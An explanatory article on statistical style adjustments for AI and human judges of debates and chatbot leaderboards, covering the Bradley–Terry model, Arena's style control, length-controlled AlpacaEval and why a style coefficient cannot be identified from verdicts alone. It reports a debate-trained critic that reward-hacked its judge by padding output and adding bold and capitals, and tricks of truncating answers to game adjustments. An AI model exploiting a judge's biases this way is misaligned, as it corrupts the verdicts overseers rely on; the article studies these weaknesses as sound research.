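# Testing whether style adjustments make judges of arguments more accurate

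## How a style adjustment changes a verdict

A style adjustment is a statistical correction for judgments that compare two texts. A judge, either a person or an AI model, reads two answers or arguments and gives a verdict on which is better or correct. The verdict often depends partly on differences in style features, which are measurable properties of presentation such as length, headings, bold type and confident wording. The adjustment estimates how much these differences influenced the judge and subtracts that amount from the raw verdict to produce an adjusted one. Leaderboards that rank chatbots have published adjusted rankings since 2024. Applying the correction to AI debates is more ambitious, because a debate usually has a right answer that the verdict is supposed to identify.

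### Debates and their judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the usual arrangement, in which two equally capable AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, tries to tell which is defending the correct one. The judge may be unable to find the mistake in an expert-level argument alone, but the opposing debater wins by pointing it out, and recognising a mistake is often easier than finding one. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, judges should pick the correct answer more often than they could from their own knowledge, and developers could then train AI systems on the verdicts.

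So far, debate has made only some judges more accurate. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges correctly answered 41.3% of questions about unfamiliar science and technology before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall may be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

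Length, formatting and confident tone can make judges less accurate because either side can use them. A debater with the wrong answer can write more, add headings and drop its hedges even if it has no better evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as extra length or jargon. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, which could be the one accusing an innocent suspect. For extra length, the estimate was 11.1 points, with a margin of error that just included zero. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges vary in how often they choose the correct answer. In a test of bias towards longer answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose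 correctly 94% of the time and the smaller Gemma 4 26B 76% of the time. When the wrong answer was worded assertively and the right one hesitantly, they scored 99% and 93%.

Training makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded for winning will drift towards whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solutions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew until it was winning on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. With a weaker judge, the critic also began to use bold type and capitals. A word limit restrained the critic but left it less room to explain a subtle error. A style adjustment instead lets the debaters write what they like and makes the correction after the judge has decided.

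### Strength, log-odds and the style term

Most style adjustments start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, as *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) recounts. Each competitor has a strength, written $\theta$, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

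$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged, so analysts fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the strengths sum to zero.

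The same model looks simpler in log-odds. If A wins with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds are zero for an even contest, positive when A is the favourite and negative when B is. In the Bradley–Terry model they are just $\theta_A-\theta_B$. (Leaderboards usually stretch the scale so that a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds, a convention they share with chess ratings.)

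Since everything on this scale adds up, style can enter as one more term:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma z.$$

Here $z$ measures how much more of some style feature A has than B, and the style coefficient $\gamma$ is the amount by which each unit of that difference raises A's log-odds. For length, a positive $\gamma$ means the judge leans towards longer texts, and a negative one means it leans towards shorter texts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several AI judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Some model families favoured the longer answer, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Because $\gamma$ differs between judges, using one judge's coefficient to adjust another's verdicts could push those verdicts in the wrong direction.

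### The two standard forms

Both of the usual ways of filling in the style term date from 2024. The first comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which estimates model strengths and style coefficients together:

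$$(\hat\beta,\hat\gamma)=\arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\sigma(X_i^{\top}\beta+Z_i^{\top}\gamma),\,Y_i\big).$$

There are $n$ votes, indexed by $i$. $Y_i$ is 1 if the left-hand model won vote $i$ and 0 if it lost. $X_i$ has one entry for every model on the site: $+1$ for the model on the left, $-1$ for the one on the right and 0 for all the others. The vector $\beta$ holds the models' strengths, so $X_i^{\top}\beta$ is the difference between the strengths of the two models. $Z_i$ lists the style differences between the two responses, and $\gamma$ holds one coefficient for each style feature. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which is large when the formula gives a low probability to the actual vote. Fitting finds the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with the smallest average loss, written $\hat{\beta}$ and $\hat{\gamma}$.

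LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each enters as a difference divided by a sum,

$$z=\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two responses' values for the feature. A further normalising step follows. The division makes differences proportional. Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, and so do responses of 40 and 20, but the ratio is 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, which is closer to what a reader would notice. Length turned out to matter most, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 or less for each of the others.

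The site, now called Arena, still works this way. A May 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* adds two features to the fit for votes from one new source. One accounts for an advantage of the left-hand position, and the other for models from the same organisation as the model behind earlier turns of the conversation. Other leaderboards have their own versions. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, standardises each difference so that a coefficient describes the effect of one standard deviation. It describes the adjusted score as the preference that remains once measured presentation is in the model, which is not the same as pure skill.

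The second form corrects AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the voters. A model under test and a fixed baseline model both respond to 805 instructions. For each pair of responses the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, outputs a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit those outputs with three terms:

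$$q=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\delta_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, $x$ is the instruction, and $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge favours $m$. As before, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the two models. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of their responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length across instructions. The function $\tanh$ flattens large values towards $1$ or $-1$, so the thousandth extra word has less effect than the hundredth. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the judge when it compares $m$ with $b$. In the last term, $\delta_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ describe how each model's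 chances change with difficulty.

The correction itself is a deletion. Once the fit is complete, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average what is left:

$$\text{adjusted win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\delta_x\big)\big],$$

with $\mathbb{E}_x$ for the average over instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would have been had both models written responses of equal length. It still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and exchanging model and baseline turns 60% into 40%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ guards against a trick in which a developer cuts a model's bad answers short so that their brevity takes the blame for their losses.

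Arena's adjustment estimates a single length coefficient for all models and all voters, while AlpacaEval's estimates a separate one for every model it tests. Both produce a score for a whole model, and the arguments made for them also concern whole models. LMSYS pointed to a changed ranking, while Dubois and colleagues pointed mainly to closer agreement with Arena's ranking.

### Adjusting a single verdict

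A score for a whole model is of little use in a debate. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of every question, and Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles. When the same model argues both sides, $\theta_A-\theta_B$ is zero if $\theta$ is the strength of a model, so the ranking gives no information about which side is right. The comparison needs the strengths of the two arguments the judge sees. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model with a separate strength for each text, a coefficient for each style feature and a constant for the advantage of being shown first.

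To test whether an adjustment makes verdicts more accurate, then, one has to adjust them one at a time. If the judge gives argument A the probability $p$, the adjusted probability $p'$ follows from

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\gamma z.$$

With several features, the adjustment subtracts a term for each. It assumes $\gamma$ is known, and it is hard to say whether $\gamma$ can be determined from verdicts alone.

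The adjustment also needs a probability, because a bare "A wins" has no finite log-odds to subtract from. Some AI judges output a probability directly, as AlpacaEval's does. Otherwise, one can repeat the judgment and count the votes. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate, so six votes out of eight became 0.75. With human judges, several people can read the same debate, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, which planned for five readers of each manipulated debate and twenty of each unmanipulated one. Confidence ratings are a poorer substitute. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges rated their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100. A judge who picks A with a confidence of 0 presumably thinks the odds are about even, not that A is certainly wrong.

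A probability estimated from eight votes is imprecise. When six of the eight votes agree, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.8, nearly as large as the style term in the example below. When all eight agree, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite adjustment can overturn the verdict. A common fix is to add half a vote to each side, which turns eight out of eight into a probability of 0.94, with log-odds of 2.8. But then which verdicts an adjustment can overturn depends partly on the choice of fix.

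This example uses invented numbers. A judge gives argument A a probability of 0.70, so A's log-odds are $\ln(0.70/0.30)\approx 0.85$. Argument A has 300 words and argument B has 150, so the normalised length difference is $150/450\approx 0.33$. Suppose the length coefficient is 3. (This coefficient applies to the plain ratio, so it can't be compared with Arena's 0.249, which applies to a feature that has been normalised further.) The style term is then $3\times 0.33\approx 1$. Subtracting it leaves log-odds of about $-0.15$, which lowers A's probability to 0.46 and changes the verdict from A to B. The calculation doesn't take into account which debater was right, so if A's answer was correct, the adjustment has introduced an error.

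With the same two arguments and the same coefficient, other raw verdicts would have fared differently:

| Raw probability for A | Raw log-odds | Adjusted log-odds | Adjusted probability for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.41 | −1.41 | 0.20 | B, as before |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.31 | changes to B |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.46 | changes to B |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.60 | A, as before |
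| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.77 | A, as before |

A verdict flips only if the style term favours the winner and is larger than the winner's lead in log-odds. In this example, the winner's raw probability must be below 0.73. If A had been three times as long as B instead of twice, the style term would have been 1.5 and the limit 0.82. Because the ratio cannot exceed 1, a coefficient of 3 cannot overturn any verdict above 0.95, however much the lengths differ. The adjustment can therefore change almost none of the verdicts of a judge that is nearly certain about everything, even if style is what made it certain.

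The number of verdicts close enough to flip depends on the judge and the material. Xu and colleagues found that 43% of the pairs in their data were uncertain by the judge's own probabilities, yet GPT-4o-mini reversed only 8% of its verdicts when they sampled it again.

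## What a changed ranking does and does not show

Saying that a style adjustment works can mean that it changes the ranking, that it makes the ranking less sensitive to style (so a model or debater gains less by writing more or adding headings), or that it makes verdicts correct more often. Only the last would make debate a better way of finding right answers. Most of the evidence developers offer for these adjustments is about changed rankings and reduced sensitivity, and neither implies that verdicts are correct more often.

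### Why better verdicts do not follow

A style adjustment can change a ranking even if it has the wrong size or sign, because subtracting almost any style term will change some scores. Suppose a judge's true length coefficient is 1 but the adjustment subtracts 3. The adjusted verdicts then have a length coefficient of −2, so they favour short arguments twice as strongly as the raw verdicts favoured long ones.

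Even with the right coefficient, the number of changed verdicts isn't enough to tell whether an adjustment made the judge more accurate. If an adjustment flips 20 verdicts in 100 debates, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points when 15 of the flips correct errors and 5 introduce them, and falls by 10 points when those numbers are reversed.

Reducing a judge's sensitivity to style is harder than changing a ranking, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A judge that tosses a coin is completely insensitive to style and right half the time. If a judge always picks the longer argument, an adjustment that removes the effect of length leaves it guessing. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 50% if the right side is longer in 70% of debates, but rises from 30% to 50% if the right side is longer in only 30%.

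Removing a feature's effect is safe when the feature is spurious, meaning that it influences the judge but carries no information about which argument is right or better. An informative feature goes along with real quality, so removing its effect also removes evidence.

A correct ranking can also rest on many wrong verdicts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to 60 of 100 questions, and the judge errs 30% of the time whichever model is better. A wins 42 of those 60 comparisons and 12 of the other 40, so it ranks first with 54 wins even though 30 verdicts are wrong. A leaderboard can tolerate such errors because it averages many verdicts, but the outcome of a debate about one question depends on a single verdict.

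### Arena's changed rankings

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, contrary to anecdotal experience. Once they controlled for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

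The new ranking's fit with users' experience is only weak evidence in its favour, because those impressions were informal and were also the reason for doubting the old ranking. Li and colleagues called their analysis observational. They used the votes as they came and did not vary the length of responses while holding everything else fixed. They also noted that step-by-step reasoning can make a response both longer and better, in which case style control may treat part of a real advantage as style. They hoped to run randomised trials to find out.

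*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which Arena published in April 2025, extended the method to adjust for the number of emoji and the tone of each response, which an AI model graded from very negative to very positive. The ranking changed again, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and Claude 3.7 rising. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses did so 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. For those users a harsh tone is part of a good response, and removing its effect penalises the model for doing as they asked. Arena described this analysis as observational too, and warned that positive tone might be correlated with better answers.

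Each list of features produced its own ranking, and the size of the changes is no reason to trust one list over another. Arena has since applied style control selectively. In August 2025 it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes there differently from votes in ordinary chat. The leaderboard history that Arena released in April 2026 has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, and a single version for each of the other six arenas. Arena may never have added emoji and tone to its standard features. When LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, published 140,000 conversations, the data it supplied for style control were counts of tokens and formatting.

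LMArena also found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025, so voters' response to style was not an accident of one month's data. But the coefficients could be just as stable if longer responses really were better.

### The tests of length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues' adjustment changed the ranking a good deal. One older version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while an open model based on Mistral, with responses more than twice as long, fell eight places. Besides reporting the new ranking, they tested sensitivity to length, resistance to cheating and agreement with human voters.

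"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested how much win rates depend on verbosity by prompting the same models to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, competed against its own standard responses. Its raw win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the verbose one. Adjusting for length changed these to 41.9% and 51.6%. The typical spread of a model's win rate across the concise, standard and verbose prompts, measured as a normalised standard deviation, fell from about 25% to 10%.

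This is good evidence that the adjustment reduced sensitivity to length, because the experimenters changed the length on purpose. It doesn't show that accuracy improved, since nobody knows how large the spread should have been. Claude 2.1's adjusted win rate still ranged from 18.2% with the concise prompt to 30.3% with the verbose one. If that gap was leftover bias, the adjustment did too little. But a concise response may leave out something the reader needs, and if the detailed responses were better, closing the gap would have been an overcorrection.

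AlpacaEval penalises large length coefficients, a form of regularisation, to stop models from gaming the length adjustment by truncating their responses. To test this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the resulting set was 3.7%. The adjustment raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it, still more than three times the raw rate. The raw rate is surely the most accurate description of the responses actually submitted, so in this test the adjustment made the score less accurate, and the penalty only partly corrected the error.

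Dubois and colleagues ran the same tests on two simpler corrections. Length-normalising divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the model's responses and the baseline's. Length-balancing calculates one win rate for questions where the model's response was longer and another for those where it was shorter, then averages the two.

| Score | Correlation with Arena | Spread across prompts | Points gained by truncation |
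|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

All three corrections reduced the spread and raised the correlation with Arena. But truncation would have raised the length-balanced score by 40.8 points, so a correction can do well on both measures and still be badly wrong about particular responses.

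### What agreement with voters can prove

Dubois and colleagues measured agreement with Arena by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. With the 38 models that AlpacaEval and Arena had in common, a rise from 0.94 to 0.98 means that the typical difference (the root mean square of the $d_i$) shrank from about 3.8 places to 2.2. A bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07. That falls just short of the usual threshold of 0.05, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

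A bigger problem is that Arena's ranking, the standard used in this comparison, was based on human votes that had not been corrected for style. LMSYS introduced style control only in August 2024, months later. Dubois and colleagues call the votes a "silver standard" and say that voters may attend more to surface features than to things that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy. LMSYS's length coefficient later showed that voters tended to choose longer responses.

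It may seem odd that removing a taste for length brought the AI judge closer to voters who share that taste. The likely reason is that the AI judge's taste was stronger. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen, and why it leaves accuracy open. Give each model a score $u+kL$, where $L$ is the typical length of its responses, $u$ is the part of the score unrelated to length, and $k$ is the weight on length. If $u$ and $L$ are uncorrelated and vary equally across models, two scores with weights $j$ and $k$ have the correlation

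$$\frac{1+jk}{\sqrt{(1+j^2)(1+k^2)}}.$$

Let the voters' weight be 0.2, the raw judge's 0.6 and the adjusted judge's 0. The judge's correlation with the voters then rises from 0.94 to 0.98, the same figures as in the real comparison. Its correlation with true quality depends on how much weight length deserves:

| Weight that length deserves | Correlation with voters, raw to adjusted | Correlation with true quality, raw to adjusted |
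|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 1.00 to 0.86 |

In the top row, length is spurious and the adjustment is a complete success. In the bottom row, longer responses contain more sound reasoning, hurried voters give them too little credit, and the adjustment makes a perfect ranking worse. The break-even weight is about 0.28. Agreement with voters is the same throughout, so we can't use it to tell whether the adjustment succeeded.

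None of this matters much if the aim is to predict what people will prefer. AlpacaEval is a cheap substitute for Arena, used while a model is in development and live votes would cost too much. For that purpose, human choices are the right standard, including any liking for length. AlpacaEval's designers at first did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias. They added a correction when it became clear that developers could exploit the AI judge's bias in ways that human bias would probably not allow. Closer agreement with voters directly supports that decision.

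A debate has a different aim, because the right answer doesn't depend on what people choose. In the study by Liu and colleagues, an AI judge that agreed perfectly with the readers of detective stories would have accused the same innocent suspects. Votes carry some information about truth, since people generally prefer a correct response when they can recognise one, but debate is meant for questions on which they often can't.

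In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that combines votes with separate labels for factual accuracy, based on more than 2 million claims from real conversations. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, the system extracts claims that can be checked on the web, tests each with several verifiers and gives the results a default weight of 25%. The page calls the checking "very pedantic" and says it may not always match what is most useful to people.

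### Agreement with the original verdicts

Another approach compares adjusted scores with the judge's own original ones. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit how far a change of style can move an AI judge's scores. Let $D$ be a batch of responses, $D'$ the same batch with one response reformatted or reworded but its relevant content intact, and $M$ the procedure that produces the final scores. Their guarantee is

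$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert_2>\tau\big]\le\delta,$$

which means that a random change of this kind moves the scores by more than a tolerance $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. To meet it, they measure how much such changes move the judge on average, shrink all scores towards a common centre and add random noise.

They tried this with four AI judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. With $\delta=0.01$, the final scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias stayed above 80%. (The paper gives $\tau$ as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another, a tenfold difference in strictness.)

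The retained correlation measures how much of the original ranking users keep when they adopt the guarantee, which is almost all of it at 99% and much less at 61%. It doesn't measure whether the original ranking was worth keeping. If a judge had ranked responses purely by length, a correlation of 99% would mean that nearly all of that bias remained. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four judges, kept a nearly perfect correlation in one test, but that doesn't make it a good judge.

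Shrinkage also shows that an adjustment can limit how far style moves scores without changing any verdict. It replaces each score $s$ with $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\mu$, where $\mu$ is the centre and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\mu=5$, scores of 9 and 3 become 5.4 and 4.8. Restyling a response moves its score only a tenth as far, but the gap between the scores is also a tenth as wide, so the same response wins and any restyling that would have reversed the verdict before still reverses it.

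The added noise can change who wins at random. If the judge is right more often than not in close cases, random reversals will on average make it less accurate. Feuer and colleagues say that their framework "makes no claims about absolute accuracy". They aim for the judgment the same judge would have given without the unwanted bias, which they note need not be correct.

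## Why verdicts alone cannot separate style from quality

Subtracting $\gamma z$ from a verdict requires a value for $\gamma$. Xu and colleagues showed that $\gamma$ cannot be estimated from the verdicts alone if every argument has its own strength. Two analysts can then disagree completely about which arguments are good and still fit the same verdicts equally well. This is a practical problem because verdicts are easy to collect and correct answers are often unavailable.

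### Two explanations of the same verdicts

Give each argument $i$ a quality $\theta_i$, meaning its strength apart from style, and a fixed style value $x_i$, such as its length in hundreds of words. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma(x_A-x_B).$$

Now take any number $d$, add $d\,x_i$ to every quality and subtract $d$ from the style coefficient:

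$$(\theta_A+d\,x_A)-(\theta_B+d\,x_B)+(\gamma-d)(x_A-x_B)=\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma(x_A-x_B).$$

The terms in $d$ cancel for every pair of arguments, so every win probability stays the same. Verdicts can therefore determine only the sum $\varphi_i=\theta_i+\gamma x_i$, up to a constant. This sum is the argument's apparent quality, which is its real quality plus whatever the judge adds for style.

Here is an example with three invented arguments:

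| Argument | Words | Quality if $\gamma=1$ | Quality if $\gamma=0$ | Apparent quality either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 200 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With $\gamma=1$, the judge is strongly biased towards length, and C is the best argument and A the worst. With $\gamma=0$, the judge ignores length, and A is the best. Both versions predict that A beats B 69% of the time, A beats C 62% of the time and C beats B 57% of the time. A third version, in which the judge dislikes length ($\gamma=-0.5$), makes the same predictions but ranks B above C.

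Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data of the given kind would determine it. In this model, apparent quality is identified, but $\gamma$ is not.

### Why more comparisons do not help

Xu and colleagues checked this on real verdicts from four open-weight AI judges. The judges compared short overviews of the Moon, each a list of six statements, some true and some false. Every list came in a terse version and a longer one that added an empty but authoritative-sounding clause to each statement. In one analysis, the researchers gave each version its own quality, as if the two were unrelated texts.

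The check uses the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with given settings assigns to the judge's verdicts. Its natural logarithm is measured in nats. A setting that scores 1 nat higher than another makes the verdicts about 2.7 times as probable, and settings that differ by 0 nats fit the verdicts equally well. To measure how precisely the verdicts determine $\gamma$, one fixes $\gamma$ at some value, chooses the other settings that maximize the log-likelihood, and records that maximum. Repeating this for other values of $\gamma$ gives the profile likelihood. If it has a sharp peak, only a narrow range of $\gamma$ values fits the verdicts well.

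The profile likelihood was flat in all 48 pools (a pool is a set of texts that a judge compared with one another), changing by 0.0000 nats as $\gamma$ moved across a range of 2. The smallest pools had 16 texts. The largest had 80 texts and 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but the extra comparisons added no information about $\gamma$. The test must adjust everything else at each step. An earlier version held the qualities fixed while $\gamma$ moved, which produced a large but meaningless drop in likelihood.

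Any other result would have pointed to a bug, given the algebra. The mathematics is also older than AI judges. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) notes that a Bradley–Terry model with a free score for every item and a term for the items' features has too many parameters. Xu and colleagues write that their theorem would not surprise a psychometrician, but they object that people who correct AI judges report the style coefficient as if they had measured it.

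Unlike $\gamma$, the advantage of being shown first can be estimated from verdicts alone. If the judge reads the same two arguments in both orders, any change in its log-odds must come from the order, since quality and length are unchanged. An argument has only one length, so ordinary verdicts contain no such comparison for $\gamma$.

### How a prior picks the split

Software will nevertheless return a value for $\gamma$, because most fitting methods include a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before any data come in. Xu and colleagues' prior takes the form of a penalty on large values:

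$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $\tau$ set how heavily the fit penalises large qualities and a large coefficient. Since every split of apparent quality fits the verdicts equally well, the penalty alone decides between them. With plenty of data, so that the $\varphi_i$ are known, the smallest penalty comes from

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{\sum_i(\varphi_i-\bar\varphi)(x_i-\bar x)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2+1/(\lambda\tau^2)},$$

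where the bars denote averages. If the last term is small, this is the slope of the straight line that best predicts apparent quality from style. The fit therefore treats the whole tendency of longer arguments to do better as bias, and the qualities left over have no correlation with length.

In the example, the slope is 0.25. The adjusted qualities are 2.25 for A, 1.70 for B and 2.25 for C, so the longest and shortest arguments tie. They would tie whatever the judge's verdicts were, even if the judge picked A over C 99 times out of 100. When three lengths are evenly spaced, adjusted quality can be uncorrelated with length only if it is equal for the longest and shortest arguments.

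Penalising only the style coefficient would instead set $\gamma$ to zero in this model and attribute everything to quality. Dubois and colleagues intended a milder version of this when they penalised AlpacaEval's length coefficient. They wanted differences between models to explain poor results first, and length to explain the rest.

Fan and colleagues make the assumption explicit by requiring the items' intrinsic scores to be uncorrelated with their features. This holds by definition, because they define an intrinsic score as the part that the features cannot explain. One of their example features is a basketball team's ability to make three-point shots, which nobody would subtract when judging how good the team is. With arguments, someone has to decide whether length contributes to quality, as three-point shooting does, or is irrelevant to it, like the colour of a team's shirts.

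### When the assumption starts to do harm

Xu and colleagues simulated a judge with a known bias assessing texts of known quality, and varied the correlation between quality and style. They measured how many of the best texts ranked at the top. Adjusting for style helped steadily less as the correlation rose, and began to do harm near 0.45.

Across configurations, the turning point ranged from 0.22, when the judge's true style coefficient was 0.5, to 0.60, when the coefficient was 3. It also rose with the size of the pool, from 0.22 with 15 texts to 0.52 with 60, but the strength of the priors made little difference. Xu and colleagues warn against using 0.45 as a threshold for a new task.

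A simpler calculation shows why a more biased judge tolerates more correlation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between quality and style, and let $b$ be the spread of the judge's style bonus $\gamma x$ divided by the spread of quality. With unlimited data, the scores' correlations with true quality are

$$\text{raw: }\frac{1+b\rho}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2b\rho}},\qquad \text{adjusted: }\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The adjusted figure assumes that the adjustment removes everything correlated with style. When style matters to the judge as much as quality does, so that $b=1$, the results are:

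| Correlation between style and quality | Raw score's correlation with quality | Adjusted score's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The break-even point is 0.50 here. It falls to about 0.19 for a mildly biased judge with $b=0.2$ and rises to about 0.59 for a heavily biased one with $b=2$. A nearly unbiased judge gains little from the adjustment and can still lose the evidence that style provides.

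The correlation is also likely to change over time. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature may predict preferences at first but stop doing so once developers optimise for it. If debaters trained to win learn to pad weak arguments, length will become a poorer sign of quality, and an adjustment that was harmful early in training could become useful later.

### One strength per model

The proof doesn't cover Arena or AlpacaEval, because both fit one strength per model and a model writes many responses of different lengths. Cancelling a change in $\gamma$ would require a separate quality for each response. Suppose two models each win half the time when their responses are equally long, but the first wins 60% of the time when its response is twice as long as the other's. In the second case, the length ratio is 0.33 and the log-odds are 0.41, so $\gamma$ is about 1.2.

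This structure provides far more data than unknowns. For 128 models and 805 instructions, AlpacaEval's formula fits 1,189 parameters to 103,040 judgments.

Even a precisely estimated length coefficient may be the wrong amount to subtract. If a model's longer responses are also its better ones, the model's single strength score cannot reflect the difference in quality, so the length coefficient includes that extra quality as well as the judge's bias. AlpacaEval's instruction-difficulty term only partly solves this, because a model can give a long, good answer to one hard question and a short, bad answer to another.

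In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare the results. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the longer document was also the one meant to be better. The lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time, which could reflect good judgment, a preference for length or both.

The lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, so a regression on the gap might suggest that length hardly matters. Yang and colleagues then had the weaker documents rewritten to be longer than the excellent ones. In 300 repeated comparisons, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. If so, an adjustment based on the size of the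 gap would have been far too small.

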